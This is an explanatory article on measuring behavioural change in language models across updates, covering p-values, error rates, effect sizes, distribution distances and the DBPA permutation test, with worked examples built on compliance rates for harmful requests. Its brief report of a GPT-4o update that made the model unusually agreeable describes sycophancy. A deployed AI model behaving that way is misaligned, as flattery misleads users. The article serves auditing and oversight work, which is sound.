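# Effect sizes and error rates in audits of changes in AI behaviour

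## What does it mean to say that an AI system's behaviour has changed?

An audit of behavioural change tests whether an AI system now acts differently by comparing two collections of its outputs, usually one from before an update and one from after it. Most published methods deal with large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which write text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Developers frequently change these models by fine-tuning them (training them further on new examples), quantizing them (storing their numbers at lower precision to cut costs) or rewriting the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede each user's message).

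Any of these steps can change behaviour that nobody meant to change. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) describes the developer's basic auditing problem as finding the effects of a modification beyond its primary objective. In *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, Richter, He and colleagues (2024) describe a company that keeps fine-tuning a model after release and wants early warning of drastic shifts in areas unrelated to the update. They also describe a regulator who has certified a model and must check periodically that the public version still behaves as certified. The regulator has only API access, so it can send prompts and read the replies but cannot inspect the model's internals.

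Customers of a hosted model are in much the same position as the regulator. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, point out that a model's public name can stay the same while the provider changes its weights (the numbers that training sets), its system prompt or its safety filters. In April 2025, OpenAI released a training update that made GPT-4o unusually agreeable and withdrew it within four days, without changing the model's name. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, audited four models for bias in September 2025 by having them decide whether to fund startups whose founders differed in name and university. A year later, only one of the four was still available under its old identifier by the same route. Its pattern of bias had changed significantly, and the extra money it gave to founders from elite universities had fallen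 by about a fifth. A year is also the longest that New York City accepts a bias audit of a hiring tool as evidence.

### Why one output before and one after prove nothing

A language model generates a reply one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities, as Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains for its Claude models. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks a token other than the most likely one. Because a reply can involve several hundred of these random picks, one prompt can produce a vast number of different replies, each with its own probability. Together, these probabilities form the system's *output distribution* for that prompt. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness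 in Language Models*, write it as p<sub>x</sub>(y), the probability that prompt x yields output y.

A single reply is one draw from this distribution, so an auditor who asks once before an update and once after it may get different replies even if nothing has changed. Suppose that a model complies with a borderline request 30% of the time, both before and after the update. The probability that one reply complies and the other refuses is 2 × 0.3 × 0.7, or 42%. If the update instead doubles the compliance rate to 60%, this probability rises only to 54%, and in the other 46% of cases the auditor sees no difference.

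A model can respond differently to the same prompt from one run to the next. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful prompts to four small open models, five times each at every temperature tested, and had another language model label each reply as refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. At temperature 1.0, between 12.6% and 23.6% of the prompts, depending on the model, got replies with different labels across the five runs. Some of these differences come from the labelling model, which does not always give similar replies the same label.

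Even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the most likely token, a model can answer the same prompt differently. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an engineering post from September 2025, Thinking Machines reported sending a model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and getting 80 different texts. The texts were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". They differed because a server processes requests in batches whose size depends on how busy it is, and a different batch size makes the hardware add numbers in a different order, with slightly different rounding. When the engineers used software that keeps the order constant, all 1,000 texts were identical, but most providers' customers cannot count on that. Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where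 Did the Update Go?*, found that re-batching an unchanged model altered not just the wording but the substance of 11% to 21% of its replies in open-ended chat.

The same noise can hide a real fault. In August 2025 three infrastructure bugs degraded Claude's replies, and one of them initially affected only about 0.8% of requests to one model. At first Anthropic could not distinguish users' complaints from the normal variation in feedback, and it later admitted that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. An auditor therefore needs many outputs from before and after a suspected change, and a method for comparing the two sets as wholes.

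### Changed prompts and changed systems

An auditor can keep the system fixed and deliberately change the input, which is called a *perturbation*. For example, Rauba and colleagues ask a healthcare question with and without an opening instruction such as "Act as a doctor" or "Act as a comedian", or alter a patient's name in a medical prompt. An auditor can also keep the prompt fixed and swap the system for a *variant*, meaning a fine-tuned, quantized or replaced version. Each comparison produces two output distributions, so the same statistical test can be used for both. An auditor can go back and collect more outputs for either version of a prompt, whereas a provider may permanently withdraw the old version of a model, leaving only the outputs that somebody had already stored.

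Whether a change produces a variant or is a perturbation depends on where the auditor draws the border of the system. In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, complained that it had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes: a lower default for how long the model reasons, a bug that kept discarding its earlier reasoning, and a new line in the system prompt that capped the length of its answers. The API was unaffected. For a Claude Code customer, the new line produced a variant, because the tool behaved differently on the same request. For an auditor testing the underlying model through the API, adding that line to the input would be a perturbation.

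### The example: from 4% to 6%

The rest of this discussion uses one example. A developer has a large pool of harmful requests that the model should refuse. The model complies with 4% of them before an update and 6% after it. Each reply gets a *behaviour score*, a number that measures one behaviour. Here the score is 1 if the model complies and 0 if it refuses. For other behaviours, the score can also fall between 0 and 1, as when a classifier rates the toxicity of a text. Compliance rates of 4% and 6% are realistic for a small model. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the four models Larsen tested, complied fully in 5.9% of its replies across all temperatures.

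Suppose the true rates are 4% for the old model and 6% for the updated one, meaning the shares that an unlimited number of requests would give. The auditor can't observe these rates, only counts from a sample. If the auditor draws 100 requests at random for each version, the counts may be 4 and 6, but they may also be 5 and 5. In about one such audit in five, the updated model will have the lower count and look safer than the old one.

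An auditor has three questions to answer. The first is whether the behaviour has changed at all, or whether two batches of outputs from an unchanged model would have differed by as much. The second is how large the change is, and the third is how often an audit of this design would be wrong. Statisticians use a different quantity for each question, and much confusion comes from using one in place of another.

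Auditors usually use a hypothesis test to decide whether anything changed. The *null hypothesis* is the statement that the test may reject, normally that the two output distributions are equal. The auditor reduces the data to a *test statistic*, a number that tends to grow as the two samples move apart. In the example, it can be the gap between the two counts. Other audits use richer data. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) repeatedly send a model the single letter "x", record the logarithms of the probabilities it assigns to possible next tokens, and use the average gap between the two samples as their statistic.

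The *p-value* is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a test statistic at least as extreme as the one observed. Suppose the auditor counted 4 compliances out of 100 for the first version and 6 out of 100 for the second, a pooled rate of 5%. If both versions really complied at a rate of 5%, two samples of 100 would differ by two or more compliances about 62% of the time, so the p-value is about 0.62 and the result is unremarkable. Because the calculation assumes that the model is unchanged, 0.62 is not the probability that it is unchanged. Many audits of language models calculate the p-value with a permutation test, which shuffles the outputs between the two groups.

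To turn a p-value into a verdict the auditor fixes a *significance level*, written alpha and often set at 0.05, before looking at the data, and declares a change only if the p-value falls below it. With 0.62 there is no such declaration, and in the example that is a mistake, since the true rates do differ. A verdict can be right or wrong in two ways:

| | Audit declares a change | Audit declares no change |
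|---|---|---|
| **Null hypothesis true** | False alarm (type I error) | Correct |
| **Null hypothesis false** | Correct detection | Missed change (type II error) |

The *type I error rate* is how often a test indicates a change when the null hypothesis is true. A sound test keeps this rate at or below alpha, so an auditor who uses 0.05 accepts up to one false alarm in twenty audits of unchanged systems. *Power* is how often a test indicates a change when a change of a stated size is present, and the rate of missed changes is one minus the power. An audit with 100 requests per version might nearly always detect a jump from 4% to 40% but seldom detect one from 4% to 6%, so its power is meaningful only for a specified change. The auditor sets alpha directly but raises power mainly by collecting more outputs.

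An *effect size* is a single number that measures how large a change is, as distinct from how strong the evidence for the change is. In the example, the effect size could be expressed as two percentage points or as a 50% increase.

### What counts as "the same"

The null hypothesis in an audit is that something has not changed, but published audits differ on what. Some test the model itself. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026), for example, tests the null hypothesis that the model's weights have not changed. This suits a customer who wants to know whether the provider has changed the model, but it fits behaviour poorly, because problems outside the model can also change its replies, as the 2025 bugs in Claude's serving infrastructure did.

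The strictest definition based on outputs requires the distributions over all text to be equal. Chauvin and colleagues use this definition, treating two APIs as equivalent only if their distributions of responses match for every prompt. Even a harmless change of style then counts as a change in behaviour. Rauba and colleagues give the example of two medical answers, one in which targeted radiation therapy "is suggested" and one that begins "We suggest". A model that switched from one phrasing to the other would give the same advice but have a different output distribution. For this reason, their own test, distribution-based perturbation analysis, compares outputs by similarity of meaning. They note that if the test finds nothing, it has found no shift in meaning that their similarity measure can detect, but the text distributions may still differ.

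A looser standard treats a model's behaviour as unchanged if the distribution of its scores on a chosen measure, such as toxicity, stays the same. Richter and colleagues use this definition, which can include a tolerance for small differences. Under this standard, a model that started answering in verse would count as unchanged if its toxicity scores had the same distribution as before.

Equality of average scores is the loosest standard for saying that behaviour is unchanged. For example, if every reply from a model scores 0.1 for toxicity, and an updated version scores 0 on nine replies out of ten and 1 on the tenth, both average 0.1, even though only the updated version ever gives highly toxic replies. Equality of text guarantees equality of score distributions, as long as the scoring method stays the same, and equality of score distributions guarantees equal averages, but neither implication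 holds in reverse.

When a score can only be 0 or 1, as in the 4% to 6% example, the two looser standards are equivalent, because the average determines the whole distribution. Both can still miss a change, since a rate pooled over many prompts can stay the same while the replies to individual prompts change in ways that cancel out. Usama and Qadir fine-tuned a model on medical material and then tested it on multiple-choice questions from other fields. Its accuracy on those questions rose by only 1.1 points, but 7.7% of its answers switched between right and wrong, and 9.9% changed in all.

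A model's overall compliance rate on harmful requests could stay the same despite an important change in which requests it complies with. In Larsen's test, the compliance rate was 45.9% on the 112 prompts about copyrighted material. If that figure and the overall 5.9% for Llama 3.1 8B come from the same replies, requests for copyrighted material account for nearly all of the model's compliance. An update that taught it to refuse those requests and to help with an equal number about weapons would leave the overall rate unchanged.

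## How can the size of a change be put in one number?

Two points and 50% both correctly describe the change in the example. Statisticians use dozens of effect sizes, which give different numbers for the same data because each makes a different comparison. The simplest apply when every output has a behaviour score. An auditor who has only the texts, or who wants to catch changes that no existing score measures, needs a distance between two whole output distributions.

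### Changes in a rate

If p<sub>1</sub> is the rate before the update and p<sub>2</sub> is the rate after it, the *difference in rates* is p<sub>2</sub> − p<sub>1</sub>, here 2 percentage points. It determines how many extra harmful replies the update causes, which is 20,000 for every million harmful requests. The *ratio of rates* is p<sub>2</sub> / p<sub>1</sub>, here 1.5. It is most useful for rare behaviours. A rise from 0.1% to 0.2% is only 0.1 percentage points, but it doubles the number of harmful replies.

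The ratio of rates depends on which outcome the auditor counts. When compliance rises from 4% to 6%, the ratio is 1.5 for compliance but 0.98 for refusals, which fall from 96% to 94%. The *odds ratio* avoids this problem. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, so the odds of compliance rise from 0.04/0.96 to 0.06/0.94, which gives an odds ratio of about 1.53. An auditor who counts refusals gets the reciprocal, 1/1.53. For rare behaviours the odds ratio is close to the ratio of rates, but for common ones it is further from 1. If compliance rose from 40% to 60%, the ratio of rates would still be 1.5, but the odds ratio would be 2.25.

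*Cohen's h*, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, is a difference between transformed rates:

h = 2 arcsin √p<sub>2</sub> − 2 arcsin √p<sub>1</sub>

The transformation stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where sample rates vary less by chance. Changes with the same h are therefore about equally hard to detect with a given number of outputs. In the example, h is 0.495 − 0.403, or about 0.09.

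| Change in rate | Difference | Ratio | Odds ratio | Cohen's h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% to 6% | 2 points | 1.50 | 1.53 | 0.09 |
| 50% to 52% | 2 points | 1.04 | 1.08 | 0.04 |
| 0.1% to 0.2% | 0.1 points | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.03 |
| 0% to 2% | 2 points | undefined | undefined | 0.28 |

### Changes in a graded score

When a score can take any value between 0 and 1, as with toxicity, the auditor can subtract the old average from the new one. *Cohen's d* divides this difference by the typical spread of the scores. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, gives the formula for two independent samples with means M<sub>1</sub> and M<sub>2</sub>, standard deviations s<sub>1</sub> and s<sub>2</sub>, and sizes n<sub>1</sub> and n<sub>2</sub>:

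d = (M<sub>2</sub> − M<sub>1</sub>) / s, where s = √( ((n<sub>1</sub> − 1)s<sub>1</sub>² + (n<sub>2</sub> − 1)s<sub>2</sub>²) / (n<sub>1</sub> + n<sub>2</sub> − 2) )

If average toxicity rises from 0.10 to 0.15 and both versions have a standard deviation of 0.10, the average has moved by half a standard deviation, so d is 0.5. Dividing by the standard deviation lets researchers compare studies that use different scales, such as 7-point and 9-point ratings. For the 0/1 scores in the example, d is about 0.09, almost the same as h.

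In small samples, d tends to be slightly too large. *Hedges' g* corrects this by multiplying d by 1 − 3 / (4(n<sub>1</sub> + n<sub>2</sub>) − 9), which lowers d by about 4% with ten outputs per version and by less than half a percent with a hundred.

A bigger discrepancy arises when the auditor sends the same prompts to both versions. The scores then come in pairs, and some researchers divide the average change by the standard deviation of the changes instead of the standard deviation of the scores. If the scores before and after have a correlation of 0.9, the changes vary much less than the scores do, and dividing by their standard deviation turns a d of 0.5 into 1.12. Lakens complains that statisticians use the name "Cohen's d" for the results of both calculations, so an audit report has to state which standard deviation it used.

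*Cliff's delta* depends only on which scores are higher. Suppose the auditor picks one output at random from each version. Cliff's delta is the probability that the new output has the higher score minus the probability that it has the lower one:

δ = P(new > old) − P(new < old)

To estimate Cliff's delta, the auditor compares every new output with every old one, then subtracts the share of pairs in which the old output scores higher from the share in which the new one does. The result runs from −1 to 1. For any 0/1 score, it equals the difference in rates. If the rate rises from 4% to 6%, for example, delta is 0.06 × 0.96 − 0.94 × 0.04, or 0.02.

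*The Dice Roll Method* (Żatuchin, 2026) recommends Cliff's delta over Cohen's d for audits of the brands that language models suggest, because the number of brands per answer is often zero and has a skewed distribution, which makes the standard deviation a misleading unit. Żatuchin's company sells a product based on the method. The paper's second version withdraws several results that came from synthetic data, but the argument against d does not depend on them.

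However, Cliff's delta can mislead when the size of a score matters. In the earlier toxicity example, every reply scored 0.1 before the change, while afterwards nine in ten scored 0 and one in ten scored 1. A new reply therefore scores lower than an old one 90% of the time and higher 10% of the time. This gives a delta of −0.8, which looks like a large gain in safety even though the highly toxic replies are new.

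### When is a change small?

Cohen proposed calling a d or h of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. *Spark-LLM-Eval* (Mitra, 2026) presents a tool for testing language models that reports Cohen's d beside its p-values and repeats these thresholds. By this convention, the change from 4% to 6% is less than half the size of a small one. Starting from 4%, the compliance rate would have to reach 8.8% for the change to count as small, 19% for medium and 32% for large. A developer could therefore describe an update as having a medium effect when it made a model comply with almost five times as many harmful requests.

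*The Meaningfulness of Effect Sizes in Psychological Research* reports that Cohen meant "small" and "large" to be relative to the field and the research method, and that he preferred to judge an effect against earlier results in the same area. The conventional values fit some fields poorly even within psychology. *A tutorial for calculating field-specific effect size distributions* cites a survey of social psychology in which the small, medium and large values of d were 0.15, 0.36 and 0.65.

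Funder and Ozer (2019), in *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research*, call the labels meaningless unless the researcher says what the effect is being compared with or for what purpose it is being judged. They cite a trial in which the correlation between taking aspirin and avoiding a heart attack was only 0.03, which implied 85 fewer heart attacks among 10,845 people. In the example, the correlation between the model's version and its compliance is about 0.046, so the update's effect is larger than the aspirin's by this measure.

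According to *Meaningful Associations Redux*, small effects can be important when they reach large populations, when the outcome is catastrophic, or when they build up over time. Harmful compliance can meet all three conditions. For example, if each attempt succeeds or fails independently, a user who tries 20 different harmful requests has a 56% chance of at least one success at a compliance rate of 4%, and a 71% chance at 6%.

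The opposite error is to treat every small change as important. *Not all effects are indispensable* found that 31 of 48 citations of an influential defence of small effects used it to justify the importance of some result. None of the citing articles considered arguments against that importance. A two-point rise in replies that begin with "Certainly" would reach millions of users and leave hardly any of them worse off. An auditor who calls a two-point change serious should therefore be able to explain how it causes harm and how often.

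### Changes that leave the average alone

Suppose all of a model's replies score 0.5 before an update, and half score 0 and half score 1 after it. The average is still 0.5, so Cohen's d is zero. Cliff's delta is also zero, because a new reply is as likely to score above 0.5 as below it. An auditor who relied on either measure would miss that the model had stopped giving moderate replies.

The *Wasserstein distance* between these two distributions is 0.5. It is the smallest average distance by which one would have to move the scores in one distribution to turn it into the other. Here every reply has to move by 0.5, half of them down to 0 and the other half up to 1. For a single score, the formula is

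W(P, Q) = ∫ |F<sub>P</sub>(t) − F<sub>Q</sub>(t)| dt

where F<sub>P</sub>(t) is the share of outputs from version P that score t or less. With equally many outputs from each version, the auditor can simply sort both lists of scores, pair the lowest with the lowest and so on, and average the gaps. The distance is in the same units as the score, and for a 0/1 score it is the absolute difference in rates, 0.02 in the example. It has no sign, so the auditor still needs the averages to see whether a behaviour has become more or less common.

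A Wasserstein distance between two pooled sets of scores still misses changes that cancel out between prompts. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) gave the same 2,000 multiple-choice questions to two small models from successive generations, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen3 8B, asking each question ten times. Accuracy rose only from 44.9% to 47.7%, but on 28% of the questions the share of correct answers moved by more than Cacioli's threshold for measurement error, rising on 306 questions and falling on 254. Some of these changes may be noise, because with ten answers per model, chance can easily move the share by 0.2 on a question that a model gets right half the time. Most are too large for that, since the median shift among the 560 questions was 0.9. Losses outnumbered gains on legal questions, so a user who chose the newer model for its higher average could have got worse answers to them.

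Computing the distance for each prompt and then averaging over prompts fixes this problem. Cacioli excluded questions that both models always got right or always got wrong. If those questions are counted as unchanged, the average absolute change per question was about 22 points, roughly eight times the net gain.

### Distances between whole distributions of text

A score measures only the behaviour it was designed for. To compare the texts themselves, auditors use measures that work on any kind of output. In the simplest case, a model that used to answer a question with A or B equally often now always answers A.

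The *Jensen-Shannon divergence* compares each version with a half-and-half mixture of the two, M = (P + Q) / 2:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(y) log<sub>2</sub>(P(y) / M(y)) + ½ Σ Q(y) log<sub>2</sub>(Q(y) / M(y))

Each sum runs over all possible outputs y, and outputs with zero probability contribute nothing. Here the mixture gives A 75% of the time and B 25% of the time. The sum for the old version is 0.5 × log<sub>2</sub>(0.5/0.75) + 0.5 × log<sub>2</sub>(0.5/0.25), or 0.208, and the sum for the new version is log<sub>2</sub>(1/0.75), or 0.415. Their average is 0.31 bits.

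The divergence runs from 0 bits, for identical distributions, to 1 bit, for distributions with no output in common. It measures how much information a single answer gives, on average, about which version produced it. Some software uses natural logarithms and returns the square root, which would give 0.46 for the same case, so the number can't be interpreted without knowing which definition was used.

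Jensen-Shannon divergence treats any two different outputs as completely different. If every score in a test moved from 0.50 to 0.51, the divergence would be 1 bit, the same as for a move from 0 to 1. A model that only reworded every medical answer would also have the same divergence as one that replaced good advice with bad.

The *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) lets the auditor decide which outputs are similar. It requires a *kernel*, a function k that takes two outputs and returns a number for their similarity. The squared MMD is the average similarity within the old version, plus the average similarity within the new version, minus twice the average similarity between them:

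MMD²(P, Q) = E k(Y, Y′) + E k(Z, Z′) − 2 E k(Y, Z)

Y and Y′ are independent outputs from the old version, Z and Z′ are independent outputs from the new one, and E is the average. An exact-match kernel is 1 for identical outputs and 0 otherwise. Two answers from the old version match half the time, two from the new version always match, and an old answer matches a new one half the time. With this kernel, the squared MMD is therefore 0.5 + 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.5.

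*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) uses this measure to check whether a provider is serving the model it advertises. It calls the squared quantity MMD, whereas *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2020) uses that name for the square root, which is 0.71 here. Squaring makes small changes look negligible. With an exact-match kernel on the labels "complied" and "refused", the change from 4% to 6% has a squared MMD of 0.0008. A change ten times as large, from 4% to 24%, has a squared MMD a hundred times as large.

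The exact-match kernel is a poor choice for long replies, because small samples may contain no two identical texts. Gao and colleagues instead favour a kernel based on the Hamming distance, which counts the positions at which two replies have the same token. It registers partial overlap, but one extra word at the start of a reply shifts every later position and can make two nearly identical texts look unrelated. With a much coarser kernel that compares only whether replies pass an automatic check, the squared MMD is the square of the difference in accuracy. This distance is easy to interpret, but it is zero whenever the two versions are equally accurate, however much else has changed.

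Liu and colleagues also define MMD as the largest difference in average score between the two versions that any function in a certain family can produce, where the kernel determines the family. The Wasserstein distance is defined the same way, but its family contains the functions whose values for any two outputs differ by no more than the distance between those outputs. In effect, each family is a large set of possible behaviour scores, and the measure is the change in the score that changed most.

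Two audit methods for language models use their own distances. Distribution-based perturbation analysis, by Rauba and colleagues, starts from similarities in meaning between outputs, and the test by Richter and colleagues uses a neural network.

### Distances above zero when nothing has changed

Many distances come out above zero when an auditor estimates them from samples, even if the model is unchanged, because random errors cancel out in a signed difference but not in an absolute or squared one. Suppose a model complies with 5% of harmful requests both before and after an update, and the auditor draws 100 requests for each version. Over many such audits, the signed difference in rates averages zero, but the absolute difference averages about 2.4 percentage points.

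The problem gets worse as the number of possible outputs grows. If an unchanged model chooses among 100 equally likely answers and the auditor collects 100 outputs before and 100 after, the estimated Jensen-Shannon divergence averages about 0.4 bits, which is higher than the 0.31 bits for the model that did stop answering B. If every reply is a long text that never repeats, the two samples share no outputs and the estimate is always 1 bit, the maximum.

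The bias in squared MMD can be corrected exactly. The simplest estimate includes the similarity of each output to itself, which inflates the average similarity within each version. For an unchanged model that answers A or B equally often, this estimate averages 0.1 with ten outputs per version and 0.01 with a hundred. Liu and colleagues and Gao and colleagues both leave out the self-comparisons. The resulting estimate averages zero when nothing has changed, so it must sometimes be negative. An auditor who replaces the negative values with zero, or takes square roots of the positive ones, reintroduces the bias.

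Other distances need a comparison of the baseline with itself. The auditor draws two separate samples from the unchanged system, the same size as those in the real comparison, and computes the distance between them. Repeating this many times gives the range of distances that occur without any change, here called the *no-change floor*. The auditor can then subtract the floor's average from the observed distance. If the floor averages 0.42 bits and the observed divergence is 0.50 bits, the excess is 0.08 bits. This correction is approximate because the bias depends on the distributions, which may have changed.

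The two baseline samples have to be the same size as the samples in the real comparison, because the floor falls as samples grow. An auditor who splits 200 baseline outputs into halves gets the floor for samples of 100, which is too high for comparing 200 outputs with 200. The two baseline samples should also come from different times of day, so that the floor includes the effects of server load.

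If the auditor cannot collect more outputs because the provider has withdrawn the old model, shuffling the existing outputs between the two groups gives a similar floor. The shuffle has to reassign outputs individually. Cacioli shuffled in blocks, apparently swapping all ten answers to a question between the versions at once. A question that had gone from one correct answer to nine would then go from nine to one, so it would still count as changed. For the two Qwen models, the 95th percentile of this null distribution was 299 questions in each direction, about what one would get by giving the 560 changed questions random directions. A block shuffle can test whether gains outnumber losses, but it does not show how many questions would have changed by chance.

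### Confidence intervals

An effect size from a sample is an estimate, and a *confidence interval* shows how precise it is. If an auditor calculates 95% intervals in many audits, about 95% of them should contain the true value. The *bootstrap* produces such intervals for almost any effect size. In Mitra's version, the software draws a new sample of the same size from the original outputs, with replacement, so some outputs appear more than once and others not at all. It computes the effect size for this sample and repeats the procedure 1,000 times. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the 1,000 results are the ends of the interval. Because this method can be inaccurate for small samples or skewed measures, Mitra's tool also offers the bias-corrected and accelerated bootstrap, a variant which adjusts the percentiles used.

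If 4 out of 100 requests succeed before the update and 6 out of 100 after it, the interval for the difference runs from about −4 to +8 points, so the data are compatible with both a substantial improvement in safety and a tripling of the compliance rate. With 5,000 requests per version and the same observed rates, the interval for the difference is about 1.1 to 2.9 points, and the interval for the ratio is about 1.3 to 1.8. The auditor would need roughly 900 requests per version for the interval around an observed two-point gap to exclude zero.

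The bootstrap fails when a behaviour does not occur in the sample. If none of 100 requests succeeds, every resample contains 100 refusals, and the interval runs from 0% to 0%. The *Wilson interval*, a formula for single rates that Mitra recommends near 0% and 100%, gives 0% to 3.7%. If an audit finds no harmful replies in 100 attempts, the true compliance rate could therefore still be close to the 4% in the example.

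Resampling individual outputs is also wrong when many of them answer the same prompt. An auditor who sends 50 prompts 100 times each has 5,000 outputs but only 50 prompts. If the model nearly always complies with some prompts and nearly always refuses others, most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of prompts. Żatuchin recommends keeping repeated answers grouped and resampling whole groups. To draw a conclusion about harmful requests in general, the auditor should resample whole prompts, keeping each prompt's outputs from before and after the update together.

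Bootstrap intervals for a distance can add to the upward bias already in the estimate, because each resample contains duplicate outputs, which increase the similarity within each group. Since many estimated distances cannot be negative, the interval may lie entirely above zero even when the model has not changed. An auditor should therefore compare the interval with the no-change floor instead of with zero.

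### Giving a distance a meaning

Most readers can understand a two-point rise in harmful compliance with little explanation, but a squared MMD of 0.02 means nothing to them. The auditor can at least compare it with the no-change floor, which is how much samples from the unchanged model differ from each other. If they often differ by 0.02, the auditor has no reason to think that anything changed. If they almost never differ by more than 0.001, the model has very probably changed, though perhaps only in its punctuation. A harmless change can produce a distance twenty times the floor, because the floor shrinks as the auditor collects more outputs while the true distance stays the same.

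Comparing an effect with a known change gives a better sense of its scale. Funder and Ozer recommend such benchmarks in psychology. A reader can compare a new result with, for example, the effect of antihistamines on a runny nose, a correlation of about 0.11. Gao and colleagues built a similar scale for language models by measuring the distances between 13 of them as they continued the same kind of Wikipedia passage. Models from one family, such as Llama, produced more similar text than models of about the same size from different families. An auditor can therefore report that an update changed a model's output about as much as replacing it with another model from the same family would have. Gao and colleagues judged commercial endpoints in this way. Auditors who have the model's weights can also create their own known changes by quantizing the model or adding a line to its system prompt.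 The benchmark and the update need to be measured with the same prompts, kernel and reply length, since each affects the distance.

Users and regulators usually want to know the consequences of a change, such as how much accuracy the model has lost or how many more harmful requests it fulfils. Some distances provide this information. With a pass/fail kernel, a squared MMD of 0.0004 is a two-percentage-point change in accuracy. The average score cannot have moved by more than the Wasserstein distance, so if that distance is 0.01 on a toxicity scale, average toxicity has risen by at most 0.01, apart from sampling error. Distances between texts provide no such guarantee. The auditor can measure both the distance and the lost accuracy for several modified models and look for a relationship, but a relationship found for quantized models may not hold for a new system prompt. For example, a prompt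 that asks for answers in French would change nearly every token but might not reduce accuracy.

### Comparing changes across models

Auditors often want to know which of several models changed most. Cohen's d is difficult to use for this, although it seems suitable because it has no units. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) provides an example. Four models worked on a task in which every submission failed, and had a tool whose description suggested relief but which did nothing to the task. At each step, the models rated how unpleasant their state was from 1 to 7. All four models' ratings fell after they used the tool, but d ranged from 0.39 for GPT-5.1 to 2.96 for Claude Opus 4.5.

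That does not mean the tool affected Claude more than seven times as strongly. GPT-5.1's ratings averaged only 2.08 at the steps where it used the tool, against 4.00 to 4.66 for the other models, so they could fall little more than one point before reaching the bottom of the scale. The paper attributes the small effect to this floor. The value of d also depends on how much the ratings vary. If two models' scores both fall by 0.1, and the standard deviation is 0.05 for one and 0.20 for the other, their values of d are 2 and 0.5. A model that answers very consistently can therefore have a large d after a change that users would barely notice.

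| Measure | What has to be alike before an auditor compares models |
|---|---|
| Difference in rates, Cliff's delta, Wasserstein distance | Prompts, scoring method and room for the score to move |
| Ratio of rates, odds ratio, Cohen's h | Prompts, scoring method and starting rate |
| Cohen's d | Prompts, scoring method, room for the score to move and spread of scores |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | Prompts, sample size and the way the auditor groups outputs |
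| Squared MMD | Prompts, kernel, reply length and variety of outputs |

With an exact-match kernel, squared MMD depends on how varied a model's outputs are as well as on how much they change. If a model always answers A and, after an update, always answers B, its squared MMD is 2. A second model chooses equally among 100 answers and, after an update, chooses equally among 100 entirely new ones. Two answers from the same version match only 1% of the time, so its squared MMD is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. Both models have replaced all their answers, so the Jensen-Shannon divergence is 1 bit for each, but their squared MMDs differ by a factor of 100.

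Models from different developers divide text into tokens differently, so Gao and colleagues converted the replies to characters before comparing their 13 models. A kernel that counts matching characters gives different values from one that counts matching tokens. Multiplying any kernel by a constant also multiplies the squared MMD by that constant, but Liu and colleagues point out that this doesn't affect the test. Two auditors can therefore reach the same verdict on the same outputs and still report very different distances.

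## How does distribution-based perturbation analysis measure and test a change?

Distribution-based perturbation analysis (DBPA) tests whether a model's answers have changed in meaning. Rauba and colleagues presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2025. DBPA doesn't need the model's weights or a score for any particular behaviour, so an auditor can use it on any system that returns text. It produces an effect size, written ω (omega), and a p-value.

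### From answers to an effect size

The auditor draws k answers to the original prompt, which serve as the baseline, and k answers to the perturbed prompt. To compare two models, the auditor keeps the prompt fixed and draws k answers from each. An *embedding model* then converts every answer into an *embedding*, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Rauba and colleagues used OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 for most of their experiments. They measure the similarity of two answers y and y′ by the cosine of the angle between their embeddings e(y) and e(y′):

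s(y, y′) = e(y) · e(y′) / (‖e(y)‖ ‖e(y′)‖)

The cosine is 1 when both embeddings point in the same direction, and it falls as they diverge.

The auditor next collects two sets of similarities. P<sub>0</sub> contains the similarity of every pair of baseline answers, and shows how much the answers vary when nothing has changed. P<sub>1</sub> contains the similarity of every baseline answer to every perturbed answer. With 20 answers per prompt, P<sub>0</sub> has 190 similarities and P<sub>1</sub> has 400. If the perturbation changes the answers' meaning, the baseline answers will usually resemble each other more than they resemble the perturbed ones, so the values in P<sub>1</sub> will be lower than those in P<sub>0</sub>.

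The effect size ω is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between P<sub>0</sub> and P<sub>1</sub>. Rauba and colleagues chose it because it treats both distributions alike, has a fixed maximum, and responds to changes in the shape of a distribution as well as its average. Cosine similarities hardly ever repeat exactly, so if every distinct value counted as a separate outcome, ω would always be at its maximum. The software therefore has to group the similarities into intervals, such as 0.80 to 0.82. The paper doesn't give the interval width or the logarithm base, so its values of ω are hard to compare with those from other software.

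Auditors reduce each pair of answers to one number because estimating a distribution over a thousand dimensions would require far more answers than anyone collects. The embeddings also contain much that is irrelevant to the question, such as what the answers are about. However, a similarity score measures only how far apart two answers are, not the direction in which they differ.

### Shuffling the answers

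Since ω is above zero even for an unchanged model, the auditor needs to know which values occur by chance. DBPA finds out with a permutation test. The auditor puts all 2k answers into one pool, randomly picks k of them to play the part of the baseline, treats the rest as the perturbed answers, and computes ω again. After B such shuffles, the auditor counts those in which ω was at least as large as in the real data. The p-value is

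p = (1 + count) / (1 + B)

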